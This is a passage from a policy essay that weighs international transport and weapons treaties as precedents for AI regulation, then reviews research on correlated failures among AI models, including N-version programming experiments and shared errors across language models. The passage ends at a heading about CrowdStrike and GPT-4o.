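The exemptions are the strongest evidence for premise 2. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft, including those used by the military, customs and police. These aircraft need special permission to fly over another country, but governments writing rules for them need only have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft. Under Article 89, the convention does not restrict the freedom of action of states affected by war.

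SOLAS generally exempts warships and troopships. MARPOL exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other state ships on non-commercial service, although governments must see that these ships follow its rules as far as is reasonable and practicable. Under the ITU's constitution, states keep their "entire freedom" over military radio, though military stations should follow the rules on distress calls and interference as far as possible.

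Governments therefore did not use these treaties to control each other's armed forces, but they still had military concerns in mind. After a war in which aircraft had bombed cities and spied on armies, the states that met in Paris in 1919 had obvious military reasons to claim complete control of their airspace. The preamble of the Chicago Convention warns that the abuse of civil aviation could threaten general security, and Article 4 forbids states to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the convention's aims. Governments probably insisted on the exemptions because they cared too much about their military freedom to give it up for safer air travel.

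Trager and colleagues propose the same division for AI. Their plan covers civilian AI, meaning everything except the systems governments have built for their armed forces, spy agencies and similarly sensitive work. They also want military arms control, but expect it to be slow and difficult, and suggest that civilian rules could be a testing ground for it.

Exempting military uses makes a treaty easier to sign but leaves civilian systems exposed to them. Civil and military aircraft share airspace, and civil and military transmitters share frequencies. Airliners flying under civil rules near the Baltic lose satellite navigation because of jamming by a state that says it is protecting itself. Military AI could likewise cause failures in civilian systems that use the same networks or the same underlying model.

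### Binding rules against hijackers, bombers and terrorists

The aviation and shipping regimes do, however, include many binding rules against hostile acts by private groups, and some of these rules took effect faster than the famous safety treaties.

Hijackings increased sharply in the late 1960s, and in February 1970 a bomb brought down a Swissair flight, killing all 47 people on board. ICAO's members held an extraordinary assembly on aviation security that June. A conference in The Hague adopted a treaty against hijacking in December, and another in Montreal adopted a treaty against sabotage on 23 September 1971.

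The Montreal treaty covers acts such as destroying an aircraft in service, placing a bomb on board, damaging navigation facilities, and giving false information that endangers a flight. To deny suspects a refuge, it requires a state that finds one on its territory to either extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The treaty exempts military, customs and police aircraft, as the Chicago Convention does. It came into force in January 1973, sixteen months after the conference, while MARPOL's oil rules took ten years to do so.

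In 1974 ICAO's Council adopted Annex 17, which deals entirely with security and has the same legal status as ICAO's safety annexes. It requires states to have a national aviation security programme and an authority in charge of it, and to ensure that passengers and baggage are screened. According to UN Today, ICAO strengthened the annex after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and introduced a worldwide programme of security audits.

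ICAO also changed a safety annex in response to those attacks. From November 2003, large airliners needed cockpit doors that could withstand small-arms fire. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An aircraft part may have to protect against both attackers and accidents, and a rule written for one purpose can interfere with the other.

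Shipping followed a similar path. After hijackers seized the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985 and killed a passenger, states agreed a convention in 1988 against violent acts that endanger ships. The attacks of 2001 led to the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which states adopted in December 2002 as part of SOLAS. Its mandatory part requires passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages to have a security plan, a security officer and a certificate. Ports that serve these ships must also have security plans. The code took effect on 1 July 2004, less than three years after the attacks. Tacit acceptance and the United States, which was passing its own port security law at the time, made this speed possible.

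These cases rule out the simplest version of premise 2, but they don't show that fear of attack created the regimes. The sabotage convention came 27 years after the Chicago Convention, and the ship and port security code came 88 years after the first SOLAS. Only one of ICAO's nineteen annexes is devoted to security. If governments had never faced a hijacker, they would still have wanted common rules on pilots' licences, lifeboats and frequencies. The history supports the claim that governments originally built the regimes mainly for safety, commerce and compatibility, and later found them useful against terrorists too.

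### Korean Air Lines 007 and Malaysia Airlines MH17

Rules that restrain governments' own weapons have developed more slowly. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter deliberately shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had accidentally strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's second investigation, completed in 1993, concluded that the crew had not noticed that the autopilot was not following the planned route.

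In May 1984 ICAO's assembly unanimously adopted Article 3 *bis*, an addition to the Chicago Convention. It requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight" and not to endanger the people on board when intercepting an aircraft. It preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, which include self-defence. It also confirms that a state may require an aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission.

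Unlike an annex, an amendment to the convention itself binds only states that ratify it, and this one needed 102 ratifications. It came into force in October 1998, more than fourteen years after the unanimous vote. Many lawyers argue that customary international law already prohibited such attacks, so the delay may have mattered less. Even so, states were much quicker to vote for the rule than to ratify it.

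The rule has not ended such attacks. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed forces were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Dutch safety investigators found that Ukraine already had sufficient reason to close the airspace before the attack, so this case also involved a failure of civil risk management.

Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council in March 2022. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law. ICAO said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. Russia denied responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

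The Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute in some eighty years concerned a missile attack, which is awkward for premise 2. But the decision came almost eleven years after the attack and could not compel Russia to pay compensation. Governments that coordinate closely on altimeters and runway lights have much less control over one another's air defences.

### What weapons treaties do to the word "not"

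Weapons treaties show that dangerous technologies can get binding rules even when the danger comes from deliberate use, contrary to what Premise 2 can also suggest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapon, and nearly every state has joined both.

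Treaties against hostile uses can also be used to regulate private companies. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that firms selling made-to-order genetic material should have to screen their orders. It finds a legal basis for this in the Biological Weapons Convention and in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. It also predicts that governments would now struggle to agree on new or expanded obligations.

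A more defensible version of premise 2 is that states agree more easily on rules about accidents and interoperability than on rules about hostile uses. The treaties discussed so far suggest that agreement also depends on whose hostile uses the rules would restrict. Governments have agreed fairly quickly on rules against people almost all of them regard as criminals, such as hijackers. They have been slower to accept limits on their own forces, and have usually wanted either an exemption or a promise that their rivals would be bound too.

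The precedent would therefore support an AI proposal that covered both accidents and criminal misuse, provided it exempted armed forces. The precedent does not show whether that exemption would be wise.

### Accident-prone fields with weaker rules

People cite aviation, shipping and radio because their rules are strong and nearly universal, so these cases can't show how often dangerous accidents lead to such rules. Finding that out also requires looking at fields where accidents cause great harm but the international rules have stayed weak or voluntary.

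Nuclear power is the most important example. The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months governments had agreed treaties on notifying each other of accidents and helping in emergencies. A treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took until 1994. It is legally binding, but its obligations are general. Members write reports on their own reactors and discuss them at review meetings, and there are no penalties for a poor report. The detailed safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are mostly voluntary.

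Nuclear rules are stricter on hostile use than on accidents. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new reactors to be designed to prevent accidents with long-term contamination outside the plant, and older ones to move towards the same goal. Governments could not reach consensus on it in February 2015 and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. By contrast, the IAEA has legally binding powers to inspect nuclear material and check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting it to weapons.

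In chemistry and biology, the rules against weapons bind more states than the rules against accidents. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents in 1993, and about twenty states have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, has 193 parties and an inspectorate that visits chemical plants. The World Health Organization's biosafety manual for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes is only guidance, while the ban on biological weapons is a treaty, though it has no inspectorate.

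Even within shipping, the accident rules have a large gap, because SOLAS largely exempts fishing vessels. An often-quoted estimate from the International Labour Organization puts deaths in fishing at about 24,000 a year. States agreed a safety convention for fishing vessels in 1977 and a protocol meant to revive it in 1993, but neither came into force. A third agreement, reached in Cape Town in 2012, still lacked the required ratifications more than a decade later.

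Access to other countries explains these cases better than the number of deaths does. An airliner or a tanker is of little use to its owner if other countries won't let it in, so those countries can demand that it meet a standard. A nuclear reactor doesn't move, so neighbouring countries can't inspect it at the border, even though radioactive material from an accident can reach them. Many fishing boats never visit a foreign port. In the terms of the tipping example, *b* is close to zero for reactors and small for most fishing boats, so even a serious hazard does not give states a private reason to join.

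Other explanations are possible, since governments guard their energy policy closely and civil nuclear technology has military connections. These few cases were also chosen to test the argument and do not cover every hazardous industry, but they are enough to show that accidents that cross borders do not reliably lead to strong binding rules. They also weaken the revised version of premise 2, because governments have sometimes found it easier to ban a weapon than to regulate the safety of a related industry.

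### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Even a well-supported treaty may fail to change anything. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the largest attempt to test this. The project took ten years, according to its leader's account on the Democracy Without Borders website. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

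In the study, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Successful treaties seemed to work by spreading norms among governments more than through slower legal processes. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make treaties more effective in other fields, including maritime affairs, the environment, human rights and security.

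This is evidence against the idea that a rule will work because it is legally binding. But it damages the precedent less than it first appears to, because trade agreements, which are the exception, rely on a threat similar to the one behind the strongest transport rules. Barrett gives an example from the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs, which WTO rules permitted, on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

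The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans trade between members and non-members in those chemicals and in products that contain them. Barrett reports that the threat of this ban was enough and members never had to carry it out. The negotiators also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, until experts advised that this was impractical.

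That abandoned ban matters for AI because Trager and colleagues propose a similar one, under which states would prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned coolant, but they can't tell by inspecting a chair whether the factory used an uncertified model to schedule deliveries. A ban on the AI service itself would be more like the part of the Montreal Protocol that worked.

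Critics of the meta-analysis can also question whether an average across such different treaties is informative. A human rights treaty that requires a government to treat its own citizens better has little in common with a radio frequency plan. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that results for human rights treaties have varied with the treaty and the method of analysis. For example, an earlier study by Beth Simmons found that ratification of the children's rights convention was associated with a weakly significant rise in one vaccination rate but no significant change in another. Some governments also ratify treaties to avoid criticism or join an organisation, with no intention of complying.

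Studies of this kind also provide little evidence about ICAO or the ITU, which have almost no non-members to compare with members. The failure of other treaties is therefore weak evidence that aviation and radio rules have failed. But it is a reason to look for specific evidence of success, such as Mitchell's comparison of the two sets of oil rules, before treating any regime as a model.

### High compliance with undemanding rules

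George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that states may comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. This casts doubt on a common defence of these regimes, that most states follow most of the rules. They also argued that "deeper" treaties, which require states to change more, give states more reason to cheat and therefore need stronger enforcement.

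The UN climate convention of 1992 is an extreme example of a broad but shallow agreement. When Barrett wrote in 2008, almost every state belonged to it and compliance was perfect, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. In 1994, Barrett had predicted that environmental agreements would tend to be either broad and shallow or narrow and deep, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*.

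Downs and his co-authors were replying to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who held that governments usually intend to keep their treaties and that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill. On this view, help and discussion do more good than punishment. Some of the aviation evidence supports it. ICAO's auditors find the worst problems in staffing and inspections, and Thailand's problems included a shortage of technical officers. But Thailand corrected many of its problems while under an American downgrade, so its recovery doesn't show which approach works better.

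Another reply is that widespread compliance with a demanding rule is possible. Under the tanker rules, almost every large tanker that needed segregated ballast tanks had them, although they were expensive and of no commercial use to the owner. But inspectors could detain a tanker without the tanks, which supports the other half of the 1996 argument.

Barrett (1998) suggests that making members comply with a treaty is less difficult than stopping other states from enjoying its benefits without joining. A threat strong enough to make a state join will usually also make it comply. This reasoning fits shipping, where a tanker from a non-member faces the same port inspectors as one from a member.

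Depth is also a poor measure of value in a coordination problem. A country that changes its telegraph code may sacrifice little, but it can then exchange messages with everyone else. A rule on which radio channel ships use for distress calls can save lives even if every government is happy to follow it.

ICAO's safety standards fall between these cases. They can require little change from rich countries, which often had a rule before ICAO did, as the United States did with collision-warning devices, but much more from a country that has to find and pay inspectors it has never employed. ICAO's mediocre average audit score suggests that many governments still find the standards demanding. It also means there is less compliance that could be attributed to easy standards.

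## Do well-intended AI systems fail together?

Premise 3 of the argument from aviation to AI begins with the claim that AI systems can fail together even when they do what their makers intend. This could happen because they share a model, training data, an update or a data centre, or because some tasks are too hard for all of them.

### Routes to correlated failure

AI systems can fail together most directly when many products use the same model. Few companies build their own large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Most rent one from a developer such as OpenAI or Google and add their own data and instructions. A product that drafts medical notes and one that checks loan applications may therefore share a model, and a fault in that model can appear in both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this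 danger and adds that regulators find it hard to track which applications a model supports. A hospital may not know which model its software supplier rents, whereas airlines in the A320 recall knew which computer was in each aircraft.

Copies of one model can also make an error look like a confirmed result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an imaginary fraud-detection system in which five AI agents have different jobs but derive from the same model. That model misreads a certain turn of phrase, so all five miss a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

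Models from different developers can share faults too, because developers use similar methods and much of the same training data. Reid and colleagues mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. Several models may learn the same wrong drug dose if many web pages repeat it, or become overconfident if raters prefer confident answers. Common technical standards could conceivably make models even more alike.

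An update can make AI systems fail at the same time. A fault that has always been in a model causes a failure only when a user encounters a case that triggers it, so the failures may come months apart. When a developer replaces the model on its own servers, every customer can get a new fault within hours, including those who tested the old version carefully. Faulty updates to ordinary software have already stopped computers in many countries at once. Customers can sometimes stay on an older version, but only until the developer withdraws it.

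Cloud services are another shared dependency. Many AI products run in data centres owned by a few large companies, and an outage at one of them can stop products built on different models. Users notice an outage more easily than a wrong answer, but switching to a second model doesn't help if it runs in the same data centre.

AI systems that share a model, update or data centre will share some failures. Most of the research is about whether separately developed models also fail on the same cases. The answer affects what a rule could achieve, since the usual remedy for depending on one supplier is to add another.

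### How correlation changes the number of failures

Suppose *N* systems each fail on a given day with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two systems' failures is ρ. If ρ is 0, one system's failure gives no information about whether another will fail, while if ρ is 1, they always fail together.

Each system has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders:

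Variance of the number of failures = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 systems and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the average is 10 failures a day whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical day is from the average, changes a great deal:

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
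| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to miss, because any two particular systems would fail on the same day only about once in two and a half years. But 1,000 systems form almost half a million pairs, and together these pairs make the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be without correlation.

Adding more systems doesn't solve the problem. The variance of the share of systems that fail is *p*(1 − *p*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]. As *N* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the variance can't fall below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls this a floor on risk. In the example with ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation of the share that fails stays above about 3 percentage points, however many systems there are.

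Correlation leaves the average number of failures unchanged, so it increases expected harm only if many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread out. A hospital, for example, can send patients to its neighbour only while the neighbour's systems work, and a bank has only so many staff who can process payments by hand. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the average damage in the example is about 110 units when ρ is 0 and about 1,100 when it is 0.1. The case for regulating correlated failure is therefore much stronger for hospitals or power grids than for software that writes product descriptions.

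### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having several teams write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used a simpler form to control the A310's wing slats and flaps, in which two programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. If programs fail independently, two that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together only once in a million.

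In 1986, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson reported a test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

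Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes in geometry. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so poor teaching at one university can't explain them.

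Knight and Leveson recount in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that supporters of N-version programming attacked their experiment. It did use only one fairly short program and mostly inexperienced programmers. But they had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

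In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later, with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

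Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, but a group of three failed only 131 times, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. The benefit may be smaller on other tasks. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study by Nogueira and colleagues of 224 programming problems found that a vote among five models' programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

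Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for their students' shared faults. If ambiguity also commonly causes AI systems to fail together, clearer instructions would prevent some of those failures without anyone having to change supplier.

### Wrong answers that different models share

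*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) was one of the early large measurements of shared errors among language models. It used two public leaderboards that record how models answer multiple-choice questions: Stanford University's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

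On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so by chance they would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

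Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs were different. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 simulated trading decisions. After removing the part of each model's behaviour explained by a simple response to prices, they also found that the remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

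These findings suggest that correlation will not disappear as models improve, but shared errors could still become rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

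Two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong on 8.8 per cent. If their error rates fall to 5 per cent while the correlation doubles to 0.6, they are both wrong on only 3.1 per cent. A regulator who looked only at the correlation would wrongly think the models were failing together more often.

The same formula explains why adding a second supplier may protect less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as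 the difference between the two models.

Shared errors also weaken inspection by AI, because a model checking another's work will approve a mistake that it would also make. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A regulator would need to test a panel of AI judges on cases where people had established the right answer before relying on it.

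### When every model is wrong

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of cases that all the available models get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of voting among models or choosing between their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Researchers usually report correlations between pairs of models instead, but Chen shows that these correlations cannot determine β for three or more models.

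An invented example shows why. Three models, A, B and C, answer four questions, and the table lists which models get each one wrong.

| Question | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A only |
| 3 | A and C | B only |
| 4 | B and C | C only |

In both tests, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and any two models are both wrong on only one, so the correlation between every pair is zero. Yet β is zero in the first test and a quarter in the second.

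The earlier example of 1,000 systems has the same ambiguity. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that about 110 systems fail on one day in eleven and none fail on the other days, or that about nine fail on an ordinary day and all 1,000 fail about once in a thousand days. Both cases have the same *p* and ρ, but an emergency planner would prepare quite differently for them.

Chen measured β directly on up to 67 models from 21 developers, in June 2026:

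| Test | Questions that every model got wrong | β |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17 of 330 | 0.052 |
| Harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 0.044 |
| Programming | 5 of 63 | 0.079 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| Science, free response | 10 of 79 | 0.127 |

On the first mathematics test, a standard statistical model that uses only the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted a β of 0.021, or 0.023 in a more detailed version. The measured rate was more than twice as high. Chen found no such gap for two AI models, but it widened as the group grew. This is probably because all the AI models fail a few questions for a common reason, which correlations between pairs can't fully capture.

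The result rests on only 17 questions. Chen's 95 per cent confidence interval for β runs from 0.030 to 0.081, so the true rate could be much closer to the prediction than the reported figure is. An error in the answer key or the automatic marking would also look like a failure by every model, and with so few questions, a handful of such errors would matter. Chen had already corrected a large mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, which used an unsuitable measure of correlation and put the gap at 32 times. Adding a model to the group can never raise β, so newer and better models will lower it if they solve any of the 17 questions.

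The science questions are the most informative part of the study for real use. When the 52 models could choose from a list of answers, they never all missed the same question. When Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the questions again, every model got the same ten wrong. Lucky guesses explain some of this difference. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, the chance that all would miss is about one in three million. The questions also became harder, and average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent. Most professional work resembles the free-response version, since an engineer looking for a fault doesn't usually get a list of four possibilities that includes the right one. But a panel of five language models marked the free responses, and models tend to share errors, so some of the marks may be wrong in the same way.

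Diversity still had some value on the mathematics test. The best single model was right on 83.6 per cent of questions, and at least one model was right on 94.8 per cent. A user who always picked the right model could therefore gain 11 percentage points, but it is hard to know which model to believe when they disagree. Chen tried software that makes this choice on a smaller group of 15 models, and it captured almost none of the possible gain.

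### What would independent errors look like?

To judge whether models share too many errors, a researcher needs a baseline for how many they would share if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the answer depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study, so researchers are partly questioning their own earlier result.

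Their main point is that models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and no model gets them wrong, while each model has a 40 per cent chance of error on each hard question. Every model would then be wrong on 20 per cent of the test on average. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect two independent models to be wrong together on 4 per cent of questions (0.2 × 0.2). The actual figure would be 8 per cent (half of 0.4 × 0.4), even though the models have not influenced each other or learned from the same source.

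Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the method infers difficulty from their own answers and would label questions as hard if all the models shared a blind spot. Even OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data can't establish whether the models were independent. On Hugging Face, which has a more varied set of models, some monoculture remained, and the models that behaved alike tended to come from the same families or contributors.

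This is a serious criticism of the claim that shared training has made models alike, but it does less to weaken the concern about safety. Knight and Leveson write that, from an operational viewpoint, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same ...". A power cut lasts just as long if every system failed because the problem was difficult. The criticism also doesn't affect Chen's count of 17 questions, since counting requires no baseline.

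The right remedy depends on the cause. If models fail together because they learned from the same flawed sources, a rule that encouraged different sources could help. If they fail because the task is too hard for current AI, models from different suppliers would fail too, and a regulator would do better to require human control of that task. In that case, it is fair to compare the models with people, who might also fail on the same cases.

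### Which arguments about hiring apply to safety?

Much of the academic dispute over monoculture concerns hiring, because companies increasingly use software to screen applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the objections and find most of them weak. Raghavan helped start the debate with a 2021 paper showing that employers can collectively hire worse candidates if they all adopt the same algorithm, even one more accurate than their own.

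The best-known objection is that one unfair algorithm could shut a person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Sharing an algorithm changes who those people are, but not how many. Kim and colleagues had simulated an earlier stage of hiring, in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked applicants at random. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who isn't hired.

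Their reply does not apply to accidents. There is no fixed quota of wrong diagnoses, so an error about one patient doesn't spare another. Unlike a job, a good second opinion can go to one patient without being taken from anyone else. If the second hospital uses the same model as the first, the patient may get the same wrong diagnosis twice. Hedden and Raghavan limit the argument to settings like hiring, lending and college admissions, and leave medicine to future work.

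They also point out that a single algorithm makes some problems easier to find and correct, because its effects are easier to trace than those of many algorithms acting together. Airbus could tell every airline to make the same repair because the aircraft had the same faulty software. If a hundred hospitals used a hundred different models, each fault would affect fewer patients, but investigators might need a hundred inquiries to find them all. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger of simultaneous failure depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and whether users have a safe version to return to.

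Hedden and Raghavan also observe that a monoculture can combine many algorithms into one. In their simulations, firms that pooled all their information about candidates hired better people than firms that each used only their own. Pooling could reduce ordinary errors in safety-related work as well, but a vote among models can't correct an error they all make. Pooling would also add another system that a bad update could break.

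Their argument from market forces is weaker for safety than for hiring. An employer has a reason to look beyond the common algorithm, because it may find good candidates its rivals missed. A hospital that pays for an unusual model, to avoid failing when its neighbours do, gets only part of the benefit. The rest goes to the neighbours' patients, whom it can take in during an emergency. Each hospital may therefore choose the popular model even if all would be safer with more variety. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma over tankers and is a reason for a rule, though a national health authority could make one.

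The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared algorithm may keep choosing what has worked so far and never learn that something else is better. In their simulations of repeated choices, several independent systems identified the better option more often than a single shared system did. Similarly, if medical software recommended the same treatment everywhere, doctors would collect little evidence about the alternatives. This kind of harm would build up slowly, without any single identifiable accident.

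### From shared wrong answers to simultaneous harm

Tests give every model the same question, whereas organisations use AI on different cases at different times, often with a person checking the result. Wrong answers to the 17 mathematics problems in Chen's study would cause simultaneous harm only if many organisations had to solve similar problems at about the same time and acted on the answers. The studies therefore show that shared errors, a necessary condition for correlated accidents, are common, but they do not measure how often such accidents happen.

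Tests can also understate the danger. Chen's measurements give 67 models equal weight, but a few models may have most of the users. And because each test covers a fixed set of working models, it doesn't measure failures caused by bad updates or data centre outages.

The closest attempt to link shared behaviour to wider harm is Ross and colleagues' simulation of a market for a single asset. The market had 100 rounds of trading, and AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As long as the AI traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value when they made up a larger share of traders, and their similarity did no harm.

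The researchers then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Every order had moved the price in the right direction under neutral commentary, but under the misleading commentary, one of the three models got the direction right only 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance.

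The researchers planted this commentary to mislead, so the second half of the experiment resembles an attack more than an accident. But an honest mistake in a widely read report could reach many AI traders in the same way. The larger limitation is that the simulated market had no well-informed human investors to profit by betting against the error. The simulation shows how correlation could turn a helpful system into a harmful one, but not how likely this is in a real market.

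Better evidence would have to come from systems in use. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes differences in developer and design as poor signs that models are independent. It argues that an audit should compare how the models behave and check that comparison against a relevant failure. A hospital, for example, could run last year's cases through its main model and its backup and check whether both would have failed on the same patients.

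Investigators could estimate ρ directly from records of failures. If 1,000 sites averaged ten failures a day in total, with a standard deviation of about ten, the correlation would be roughly 0.01 under the variance formula. Investigators would have to allow for busy days, which can raise the number of failures everywhere without any shared fault. They would also need to know which model and version each site was running, to see whether failures cluster among sites running the same one.

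Staggered updates offer a natural experiment. If a developer gives a new version to half its customers a week before the rest, a jump in failures among the first half alone would be strong evidence that the update caused them. Researchers would then have to find out whether staff caught the errors, whether the backups worked, and how many people suffered harm. People may also pass on a model's mistake even when they don't use the model to make the final decision. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) investigates whether errors that AI forecasters share spread to human predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site where predictions can be checked against later events.

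## Would correlated AI failures cross borders and need a treaty?

AI models make many of the same errors in tests, but governments make safety treaties in response to harm, so the best evidence comes from past failures of widely used systems. Four recent cases come closest to a correlated AI failure, and only one was a worldwide fault in an AI model.

### CrowdStrike and GPT-4o

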